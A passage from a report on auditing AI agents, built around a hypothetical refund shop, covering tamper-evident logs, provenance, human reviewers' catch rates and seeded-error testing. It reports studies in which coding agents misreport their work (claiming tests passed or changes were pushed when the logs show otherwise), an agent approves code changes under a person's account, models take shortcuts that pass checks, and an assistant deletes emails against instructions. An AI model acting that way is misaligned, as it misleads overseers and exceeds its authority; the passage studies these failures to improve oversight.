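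This protection takes little computation. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, presents a small software library that records each step of a workflow in such a chain. Recording took about 22 microseconds per entry, so the shop's 30,000 monthly clicks would take less than a second to record. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds. Nakrani also ran 2,000 trials in which a program edited, moved, deleted or inserted an entry, and the check detected every change. A chain is designed to reveal such changes, so the trials mainly show that the code has no obvious bug.

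The trials did not include a forger who controls the storage and recalculates the whole chain. To catch such a forger, the organisation has to store the latest fingerprint somewhere it can't alter, which Nakrani leaves to future work. The shop could email it to an outside accountant every evening. The emailed copy would also reveal whether anyone had later cut entries off the end of the log, which checking the chain alone would miss because a shortened chain is still consistent. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for networks of agents, signs each agent's entries with a key that the agent's own program can't reach. An attacker who takes over the agent then can't forge entries from before the break-in, but the protocol doesn't guarantee that later entries are genuine.

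None of this helps if an entry was false when it was recorded, as Dai and colleagues showed with false records of coding sessions. The chain even protects the false entry from correction. Nakrani states that the library assumes entries are recorded honestly.

Many tools for tracing agents may lack even this protection. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on the subject, and the descriptions of the tracing systems it reviewed do not mention signatures or any other protection against later edits. Developers can do without such protection when they read their own logs to find bugs, but auditors usually read logs that belong to somebody else.

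### Tracing where the information came from

Provenance is a record of what each item was derived from. For the €84 refund, it would lead from the payment back to the clerk's approval, then to the model's proposal, and then to the photographs, the order and the refund rules. W3C PROV, a general standard for provenance, describes things, activities and the people or programs responsible, and connects them with links such as "used" and "derived from". AuditWeave adds links of this kind to its chain. It can also store a document's fingerprint instead of the document itself, which still lets an auditor confirm that a photograph is the original file.

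A record needs more detail when a model chooses what happens next. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) points out that a record showing task B followed task A does not explain why the software chose B over C. An explanation needs the model's version, the exact input, the rule or threshold that turned its output into a choice, and perhaps its confidence. The shop's entry includes the model's version and proposal but not which photographs the model received, so nobody could repeat the step.

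Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced a decision from what supports it. A photograph of the wrong lamp might lead the model to propose €84 while supporting no refund. Software can log directly that the model received the photograph. Somebody would have to run the model again without the photograph to find out whether it changed the proposal, and whether it justifies €84 is a matter of judgment. A diagram of the trail may show all three links as identical arrows, so Wang and colleagues want each link labelled as recorded by the software, inferred later, or declared by the agent. They consider the agent's declarations, such as citations, the weakest.

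Software often loses provenance when it summarises. Long-running agents compress earlier material to save space, and *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) mentions a publicly reported case in which this removed an instruction not to delete anything. The assistant, which had access to a mailbox, then deleted business emails. In the refund shop, a customer might write that the lamp works and only the box is crushed, and a summary might turn this into "item damaged on arrival". The €84 looks well supported if the shop keeps only the summary, but an auditor can discover the mistake if the shop also keeps the original message and a link to it.

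Software can try to restore missing links afterwards. Hou and colleagues take each sentence that an agent wrote, find the passage in each source that is closest in meaning, and attribute the sentence to the best match or to the model's own knowledge. Comparing the wording instead fails almost completely, because models rephrase heavily. Their method identified the right type of source (the user's request, a web page or the model itself) for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which model wrote them. The test used only ten questions in Chinese, with 63 to 70 sentences per model. An error rate of a fifth to a third may be acceptable to a developer looking for a lead, but it is too high for an auditor who has to establish where a particular statement came from. A close match also doesn't prove that the model used the source, because it might have written the same sentence without it.

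Some links are missing because nobody recorded the step. Suppose the agent runs a script that looks up the lamp's price in an old spreadsheet. If the log contains only the script's name and output, it doesn't show that the wrong price came from the spreadsheet. People cause similar gaps. Clerk-14 might read on the courier's website that the parcel arrived crushed, then return to the refund screen and type in a different amount. The log would show a human edit with no source. No software inside the refund system could supply that source, but the clerk could by attaching a screenshot.

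### The agent's own account of its work

When a coding agent finishes a job, it normally writes a message about what it did, and this message is often what the user reads. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, checked how well such messages reflect the work in 5,851 real sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls. Each session left up to three records: the plan the agent stated, the log of its tool calls and its final report. The surrounding software, not the agent, writes the log as the calls happen.

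On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log, a figure that is low mostly because of how the researchers counted. They matched each claim to at most one action, and a typical session had 59 actions while a typical report made four claims. Four claims could therefore cover at most 7% of the actions, even if one of them was "updated all the configuration files". In a second test, a model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone. It scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, but short reports limit that score too. Even so, these results establish that nobody can reconstruct a session from its report. Reports also omitted about 1.6 percentage points more in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

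The comparison with the plan is more interesting for an auditor. The researchers reduced plan, log and report to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running a command. Let LCS(X, Y) be the length of the longest series of actions that appears in both X and Y in the same order. They then calculated two scores:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ length of report

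Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. Divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. If the agent's report describes the change and the tests, both actions are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 0.5. A positive repair score means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

The median repair score was zero, so reports in general did not favour the plan. But the score rose with divergence, with a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions, so agents that departed further from their plans tended to write reports that more closely resembled those plans. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic, because an unusual log matches both the plan and the report less well, which raises both the divergence and repair scores. The researchers ruled out record length as the explanation, but not this arithmetic effect. If the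 correlation reflects real behaviour, an agent's report is least reliable in the sessions that an auditor most needs to understand.

In one session, a coding agent's report said that all tests passed, though the agent had only searched the text of the test files and had run none of them. Another report said the agent had pushed its changes to the remote copy of the code, but the log contained no push. These examples don't establish how common such errors are. The researchers used a model to judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model found support for 67% of the claims and the human coder for only 36%. The researchers reported this failure and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The 36% isn't a general rate either, because the sample came from claims that simple matching could not settle. All the sessions involved coding agents,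 mostly Claude Code.

A model's written reasoning has the same weakness as its final report. Wang and colleagues classify it as something the agent declares, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note it never mentions. Its stated reasons therefore do not establish what caused the action.

Agents' reports are still useful as lists of claims to check. For example, a reviewer can check "Pushed to remote" against the log in seconds. The evidence for such a check has to come from outside the agent. Zhang and colleagues don't let an agent supply either the approved outcome or the evidence of the actual one, because the comparison would then become "self-attestation". Shi and DiFranzo would not let a record say "verified" on its own. They say it should name who or what did the checking, what evidence the checker used, how independent the checker was from whoever acted,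 and when the checking stopped. If full independence is impossible, the record should state what the checker and the actor have in common.

The refund shop can use its bank statement to meet that standard for payments, but it has no comparable outside record of whether anyone looked at the photographs.

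## How well auditors find errors by reading the trail

Even if the refund shop's trail were complete and accurate, and every approval matched a payment, the auditor would still have to find the mistakes by reading it. Researchers usually study this by giving people the record of one agent's run and asking what, if anything, went wrong. The participants have been users, developers and students rather than professional auditors, but the job is similar.

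The records can be long even when the task is small. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), five AI agents tried to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages, in a log of 7,230 words, and got the answer wrong (it is Braintree and Honolulu). At 240 words a minute, the log takes half an hour to read. If the shop's auditor had to read that much for each of 100 claims, the work would take 50 hours instead of 17.

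Six people then tried to explain what had gone wrong in this run and a slightly shorter one. They had 15 minutes for each and knew both the correct answer and the agents' wrong one. When they used a tool that let them edit a message and rerun the agents from there, they read for about 10 minutes before trying an edit. They described the errors well, but no better than they did with a plain viewer. An auditor's job is usually harder because nobody has told them there is an error.

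Even experienced readers who know that a run failed can disagree about where it went wrong. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people with at least a year's experience of debugging such systems read complete records of failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, though they settled every case after discussion. The three readers in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) spent between 23 and 31 hours each on a set of logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. Sometimes they had to visit websites because the log didn't show whether an agent had overlooked a fact or the fact was not online.

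The record often does contain evidence of the error, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed agent runs and found that in 72% of them, something recorded before the failure contradicted the error. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. A person reading the record afterwards could in principle use it to find the error.

### Three studies of people checking an agent

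*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how the display of a record affects people's ability to find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and shows its plan, its actions, summaries of those actions and screenshots.

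In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and checked the results however they liked. Among the completed attempts, one of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten lists of tuna recipes and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct figure. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket contained two.

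The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A cited answer explained the result in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, for example that no guests would use a museum membership. Participants could still open the full record.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged properly | Right answers judged properly | Average time |
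|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited answer | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart emphasized process the most, which may be why it did worst. But each summary came with its own three questions, so the flowchart's questions may have been harder.

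The third study was better controlled. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary Magentic-UI record for four answers and a new display for the other four. The new display added a specification that marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant place in the record. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. The counts in the first two rows of the table below were reconstructed from the published averages.

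| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All judgments that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when the reader found the error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

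The improvement from 72.9% to 77.1% amounts to two more correct judgments out of 48, both on right answers that readers no longer rejected. Readers missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. A reader's verdict of "correct" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, which would cut a 1% risk of error to roughly 0.5%. That is better than one approval from Anthropic's testers, but it took nearly four minutes of reading.

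The confidence scores are more worrying. With the ordinary record, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so an organisation could have sent the doubtful verdicts for a second look. With the new display, people were about equally sure whether the answer they accepted was right or wrong. Those who accepted wrong answers were 0.85 standard deviations more confident with the new display than with the ordinary record (95% interval 0.01 to 1.88). The interval barely excludes zero, and the estimate rests on 11 judgments per display. The study was also too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy.

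One likely cause is the green ticks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reader saw a tick. An agent's report of its own work is weak evidence, and a tick makes it look as if someone else had checked the work. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and miss mistakes elsewhere. Some redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life.

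### A right answer from a wrong method

These participants had to judge answers, but an answer can be right even though the agent did the work badly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes such a case from a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had video data on fruit flies exposed to a small light that went on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, and then average across the flies.

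The agent's figures fell within the permitted tolerance, and at first the scientists thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its method, they found it had used one fly to represent the whole group. The project's lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose there are four flies, with speeds in millimetres per second:

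| Fly | Light off | Light on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 14 | 26 | 12 |
| D | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Average of all four | 10 | 16 | 6 |

If the test accepts anything within 1 of the true averages, an agent that looks only at fly B reports 10, 15 and 5 and passes, but it would fail with any of the other three flies. A pass is some evidence that the agent used the right method, though looking at only one fly still has one chance in four of passing. The three reported averages don't show which method produced them, or that the light affected fly C four times as much as fly A. Repeating the test on other flies would probably have exposed the shortcut eventually, but with only one run, the scientists needed the record of the method.

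The refund model could take a similar shortcut by proposing 70% of the price for anything a customer reports as broken. It would then propose €84 for the €120 lamp in claim C-77120. If that is the right refund, an auditor who worked it out independently would find nothing wrong. But a record showing that the model never opened the photographs would reveal the shortcut before the model reached a claim where 70% was wrong.

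Models often seem to reach the right result by a bad procedure, at least in tests. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had three models handle requests, including refunds and returns, from simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes involved a violation, such as breaking company policy or telling the customer something false. The models date from 2025, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5, judged the violations, including its own. A manual review of 131 cases also found faults in the benchmark itself. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score. However, one of the rules only forbade the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same message, and breaking it need not affect the customer. An auditor who only counts violations would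 give that the same weight as a false statement about a refund.

### What the reader has to know

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight of an agent has four components:

- Knowledge: the person understands what the system can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: the person can see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps and assumptions, as well as its output.
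- Control: the person can direct the work, for example by restricting the agent's tools or forbidding certain actions.
- Intervention: the person can pause, redirect or undo the work in time.

Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation, but builders of the observed systems mostly provided ways to intervene. One reason is that an approval button usually takes less work to build than a record of the run that people can follow. An auditor who arrives after the run can no longer control it and can intervene only by having mistakes corrected, so the audit relies almost entirely on knowledge and observation.

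Finding the error in the fly case required both the record and knowledge of the field. The scientists could see that the agent had used one fly, and they knew that their field requires an average for each fly first. An accountant might have read the whole record without noticing anything wrong.

Expert knowledge can also make checking much quicker. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher began with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines did not rise and fall in opposition, something had gone wrong. Checking the plot saves a lot of reading, but it can't catch every error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors and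 the legs still alternate on the plot, so somebody has to know about this mistake and look for it.

The fieldwork shows how such errors escape notice, but not how often, because it covers individual cases from a single team. The team's job was to test agents, so its members had more reason than most people to read the records.

### When a better display helps

Other researchers have had more success with displays. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a diagram of connected actions. It shows failed actions in red and slower actions as larger symbols, and a click opens the details. Twenty people with experience of coding agents each answered ten multiple-choice questions on excerpts from real sessions. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Each person used VibeTrace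 for five questions and the ordinary terminal log for the other five. With VibeTrace, they answered 95% correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log.

This is a large improvement, and the comparison was fair in that each excerpt appeared in both formats. But every question told the reader what to look for and included the right answer among the options. Red symbols also help readers find only the failures that the software detected. The estimated aquarium price and the single fly would not have been marked in red, because no command had failed.

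In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students short solutions to school mathematics problems, nine in ten of them with a planted error. Students who saw the solutions as interactive diagrams judged 85.6% of them correctly, compared with 73.5% for those who saw plain text. A student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, so finding the faulty step is a better test. Students with the diagrams also did better on that, at 85.2% compared with 66.1%. All the solutions had four to seven steps, and everything the students needed was on the screen.

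Results for whole agent runs are weaker. In *AgentStepper* (2026), a tool for stepping through a coding agent's run raised the median score on questions about the run by only 3 percentage points. Three of the five people with the tool found the bug in one agent program, compared with one person without it, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

These findings are compatible with those of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. A good display helps people find something when they know what they are looking for or can check every step on the screen. It helps less when the fault is an omission, such as a source the agent never consulted. In the third study, every participant felt that the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One noted that they could check particular facts, but not whether the search was complete.

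### Detail that overwhelms and summaries that hide errors

A full record contains the errors but is hard to use because of both its length and its order. *Atlas* (2026) notes that a log follows the order of events, while a reader may ask about two findings that are far apart in it or an approach the agent abandoned. In that study, researchers who used agents drew their own tables and diagrams to answer such questions. Others read less of the record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers who described spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

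Summaries save the reader time, but what they can safely leave out depends on the error. In 44 of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a check wrongly approved something. Depending on the run, the checker should have traced a claimed fact to its source, looked at the actual state of the files or website, or compared the task with the user's original request. A summary that said "verified" would look the same in all these cases.

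Passi and Singh recommend choosing what to show based on the field, the task and the reader. In the fly example, one extra line giving the number of flies in the calculation would have been enough, but someone would have had to think of including it before the agent took the shortcut.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prefer an overview that leads into the full record, lists the agent's assumptions, and separates what the agent found to be false from what it could not find. Participants liked this information and sometimes used it to find errors. But in the second study, the specification was the slowest of the three summaries, and readers returned to the full record eight times with it, four times with the flowchart, and twice with the cited answer. In the third study, making the links easier to follow saved some time but did not help readers catch more wrong answers.

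The refund shop's auditor has 1,000 minutes a month, enough to read 33 full records at half an hour each or 500 summaries at two minutes each. Suppose that 2% of claims contain an isolated error, and that the auditor would catch 80% of these in a full record but only 40% in a summary. The auditor would then find about one error every two months by reading full records, or four a month by reading summaries. Reading summaries is therefore a much better use of the auditor's time for finding isolated errors, even though the auditor would miss more than half of those in the claims reviewed.

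The 70% shortcut is different because it affects every claim for a broken item. If the summaries omit whether the model opened the photographs, the auditor could read all 10,000 without finding the shortcut, whereas one full record might be enough. Splitting the time between ten full records and 350 summaries would still catch about three isolated errors a month and give the auditor ten chances to notice that the model had not looked at the photographs.

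## How an invalid audit goes unnoticed, and which tests expose it

Suppose the refund shop's auditor picks 300 approved refunds at random, reads the record of each and finds nothing wrong. Either the shop makes very few mistakes or the auditor missed the ones in the sample, and the report to the managers is the same in both cases.

Suppose 1% of approved refunds are wrong. A perfect auditor who checks 300 finds no errors only if all 300 are right, which has probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Nobody has measured the catch rate for refund auditors, but suppose, for illustration, that it matches the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers. An auditor who flags only the errors they notice would then flag any given refund with probability 0.01 × 0.136 = 0.00136. The chance of flagging none of the 300 is (1 − 0.00136)³⁰⁰, or about 66%.

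| Refunds that are wrong | Perfect auditor finds nothing | Auditor with a 13.6% catch rate finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 96% |
| 1% | 5% | 66% |
| 3% | 0.01% | 29% |
| 7.4% | practically never | 5% |

A weak auditor reviewing a system with a 1% error rate produces a clean report almost as often as a perfect auditor reviewing one with a 0.1% error rate.

After a clean sample, auditors usually report a 95% upper bound, which is the error rate p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For a perfect auditor and a sample of 300 refunds, (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. If the auditor catches only a share c of the errors, the sample limits p × c instead of p. With c = 0.136, the bound on p becomes 1% ÷ 0.136, or about 7.4%, which would be 740 wrong refunds a month instead of 100. To lower the bound to 1%, this auditor would need a clean sample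 of about 2,200 refunds, which takes 367 hours instead of 50 at ten minutes per refund.

### Why the log does not reveal the missed errors

When a reviewer misses an error, the log shows only another "approved", whereas a caught error appears as a rejection or a changed amount. Complaints reveal only some of the missed errors, because a customer who received too little may write in, but one who received too much probably won't.

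It is also tempting to treat agreement as accuracy. A shop whose clerks accept 97% of the model's proposals might report that people and model agree 97% of the time. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example of how little such a figure can mean. Two people each check the same 100 items, pass 90 and fail 10, and they agree on 90 of the items. If they had handed out passes and fails at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

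kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Two people who approve every case agree 100% of the time, but their kappa is undefined because their answers never vary. In the refund shop, if a clerk and an auditor each rejected a random 3% of claims, they would agree on about 94% of all claims.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. If the clerk and the auditor both accept the model's figure whenever the screen shows no warning and reject the claim whenever it does, their kappa is 1 even if every accepted figure is wrong.

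### Samples and evidence that hide errors

The calculations above assume a random sample of all refunds. Suppose the auditor instead gets the sample from the refund software, which leaves out claims with missing attachments because nobody could check them. If 400 of the month's 10,000 claims have missing photographs, and 80 of the 100 wrong refunds are among those, the error rate in the remaining 9,600 is only 0.2%. Even a perfect auditor would then find no errors in a sample of 300 refunds about 53% of the time. The shop can avoid this by drawing the sample from the bank statement and counting a refund with no photographs as unverified.

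In other cases the auditor sees every item, but only the evidence that the reviewers or the software left. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes records that would pass an audit of every case. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. From 3 October 2026, all 263 changes that did not come from an automatic updating tool had such an approval on GitHub. For 71 of them, the only approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account, and GitHub recorded it as an ordinary approval by Manji.

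Some of those approvals relayed Manji's decisions, while others rested on the agent's own assessment, and nobody recorded which were which. If an auditor had concluded from GitHub's records that a second person had judged all 263 changes, the audit would have been invalid, and reading the records more carefully would not have helped. Manji discovered the agent's role from saved transcripts of its sessions, which Claude Code deletes after about 30 days.

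An auditor who relies on automatic labels sees even less. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. In one run the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the model used 6 without trying again or mentioning the discrepancy. The automatic labels recorded that the model had recovered from the error and that it had not verified the result. Both labels were correct as defined, but neither showed that the model had silently replaced the calculator's result. Such silent replacements made up between 10% and 85% of the faults whose effect the software could determine. When people reviewed the labels, those for verification were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29.

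### How audits go stale

An audit of October's refunds is evidence about November only if little has changed. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, works out how much weight such evidence should carry as it ages. Deng considers a payment company that approves low-risk transactions automatically, sends doubtful ones to analysts and blocks the riskiest. The company audits a random share of transactions, but disputes and investigations may take weeks to show which were fraudulent.

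Deng first proves that past audits can't certify the current risk without some assumption about how fast the risk can change. Two companies could have identical audit records up to today, while all of today's automatic decisions are right at one and wrong at the other. The proposed solution is to set a maximum rate of change in advance and count the age of the evidence against the risk limit:

upper bound from the sample + (maximum change per period × average age of the evidence) ≤ risk limit

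Suppose the refund shop tolerates errors in 2% of refunds and has a perfect auditor who finds none. The sample it needs depends on how much of the limit the evidence's age has used up:

| Percentage points used up by age | Clean sample needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 149 refunds |
| 1 | 299 refunds |
| 1.75 | 1,197 refunds |
| 2 or more | no sample is large enough |

If the error rate could rise by a quarter of a percentage point each month, a sample with an average age of seven months would need to contain 1,197 refunds. At an average age of eight months, no sample would be large enough.

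Deng tested the method with simulated audits of public transaction data. For online payments, the evidence justified automating 84.4% of decisions if the risk of a wrong approval could not change, but only 5.4% if it could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day. A company therefore has a strong incentive to assume stability. In a separate simulation where the current risk was slightly above the limit, assuming no change wrongly approved automation in up to 99.96% of trials, compared with about 4% when the assumed rate of change was correct. But assuming one and a half times the true rate cut the chance of approving safe automation from 29.5% to 1.2%.

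Auditing more does not necessarily help, because the analysts who do the audits also review the payments that aren't automated. When Deng audited 5% of online payments, people had to review 27.0% of all payments, including those that the evidence didn't yet justify automating. Auditing 10% reduced the total to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%. A seven-hour delay in results also reduced how often the evidence justified any automation of card payments, from 25.4% of the time to 2.9%.

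These figures are optimistic for a company whose human auditors can miss errors, because Deng took the correct answers from the datasets. The allowance for gradual change also does not suit sudden changes. If the refund shop replaces refund-reader-3.2 on 1 December, the error rate could jump overnight, so starting a new sample is safest. Jarmak points out that a supplier can also replace a model without changing its public name, so the shop might not know that its evidence is out of date.

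### Seeded errors

The shop needs to know the auditor's catch rate to correct a clean result for missed errors. Measuring it from natural errors takes too long. In Jarmak's example, 2% of items have clear defects, so a random sample of 100 contains about two, and missing one moves the estimate by 50 percentage points.

The shop can instead mix known mistakes, called seeded errors, in with real cases. Suppose it plants 50 wrong refunds among the records the auditor reads, and the auditor finds seven. The estimated catch rate is 14%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 26%. If the auditor finds no errors in a sample of 300, the upper bound on the error rate, corrected for missed errors, could be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. Reading the 50 planted records takes over eight hours, about half of the auditor's 17 hours a month. Someone also has to invent believable claims and keep them out of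 the real payment file.

Airports have long used this method in the form of threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. Airports use the hit rate to decide who needs more training. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found a hit rate of 88% at one European airport. They also asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. About 34% contained visible artifacts or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Some of the 88% may therefore reflect skill at spotting fakes, but the researchers still consider the method useful because two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

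Undercover tests can give a very different impression. According to Good Morning America, a 2015 report found that US screeners failed to stop undercover inspectors carrying weapons or explosive materials 95% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 88%, because it comes from a different country and the inspectors tested the whole checkpoint instead of one X-ray image. But it shows why a high score on planted images cannot be used to measure how well the whole system performs.

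Even undercover tests can overstate performance. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), testimony from the US Congress's audit agency, describes tests that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran with its own local staff. Screeners generally did worse when an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, and TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. GAO also found that nearly 14% of airports reported no results from projected images in fiscal year 2013. Earlier, some new X-ray machines had run for long periods with image projection switched off because of software problems.

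Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, students searched for both T and O, and planting only one of the letters made them no better at finding the other.

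This is a good reason to plant errors regularly, but it limits what the score means. If the shop plants only wrong amounts, its auditor may get better at noticing wrong amounts but not forged photographs. Similarly, according to GAO, the TSA concluded in 2017 that projected images keep screeners alert but give little guidance on how to train them.

Planting errors tests an audit only against errors that somebody has thought of. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined the first 15 incidents in an agent system in daily use to see whether its existing audit could have caught them. The audit could have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, its design had not accounted for that kind of failure. The researchers also injected 16 failures and caught all of them only after adding checks for gaps that the exercise had exposed.

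If a test counts only the planted errors found, an auditor who flags every refund gets a perfect score. The shop therefore also has to count false alarms, and it has to make sure that its list of planted errors is right. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a mistake in its own earlier answer key. The researchers now accept a test case only if a separate program finds exactly the rule violations they meant to plant.

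### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, a second person judges a claim without seeing earlier answers. The shop would give this person the photographs, the order and the refund rules, but not the model's €84, the clerk's decision or the auditor's verdict. The reviewer would enter their own amount, and the shop would then compare it with the earlier answers. At six minutes a claim, 300 claims would take 30 hours.

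This prevents the suggested answer from influencing the judgment and can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. It also produces disagreements that are not errors, since one careful person may value a cracked base at €84 and another at €80. The shop needs to decide in advance how large a difference matters and who settles it. Jarmak recommends that experts judge the same cases independently, discuss their disagreements, clarify the rules and repeat the exercise on new cases.

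Some of the 300 should be routine claims that the clerk and the model agreed on, because the shop will never find the mistakes they shared if it rechecks only their disagreements. Even then, blind re-review cannot expose an error that the stored evidence does not show. For example, if a customer sends a photograph of somebody else's broken lamp, a second person will probably believe it too.

### Two auditors who count their shared finds

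Two independent auditors can estimate how many errors neither of them found. Suppose both read the same refunds, and one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and three errors are on both lists. The first auditor found three of the second's ten, which suggests a catch rate of 30%. If 12 errors are 30% of the total, there are 40. The general formula is:

estimated total = first auditor's errors × second auditor's errors ÷ shared errors = 12 × 10 ÷ 3 = 40

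Together they found 12 + 10 − 3 = 19 different errors out of an estimated total of 40, so an estimated 21 remain unseen. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate wildlife populations. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses its use with two inspectors and notes that it requires knowing how many defects both found, not just how many each found. The estimate is unstable when so few errors are shared, since two shared errors would give a total of 60 and four would give 30.

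A larger problem is that the auditors may miss the same errors. Suppose there are 100 wrong refunds, but 60 leave no sign in the record. If the auditors catch 30% and 25% of the other 40, they will on average find 12 and 10, with three in common. The formula again estimates a total of 40, although there are 100 errors and the auditors have missed 81 of them. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) reports that this kind of dependence is common in public health and population surveys, where it makes the estimate too low. If the auditors specialise in different errors, they share few finds and the estimate is too high.

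Anthropic's tester study provides a check on the formula because the true number of dangerous commands, 1,053, is known. The testers refused 143 commands and the classifier blocked 937, with 137 in common, so the formula estimates a total of 978. That implies both missed 35 commands, but they actually missed 110. The estimate of missed commands was about a third of the true number because the classifier was somewhat more likely to miss commands that the testers also missed.

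The method also takes a lot of time when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1%, the shop would need about 4,000 refunds to include 40 errors. If two people each spent six minutes on every one, the work would take 800 hours, compared with 1,000 hours to check every claim once. The method makes more sense for a small group of risky claims, provided nobody applies the result to the rest.

### Replay and recalculation

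In a replay, software reruns a recorded case to see whether it produces the recorded result. This tests whether the record is complete and accurate. Adeniji and colleagues, for example, replayed every calculator call in 10,881 recorded runs and reproduced all the results, which confirmed that they had planted the faults they intended.

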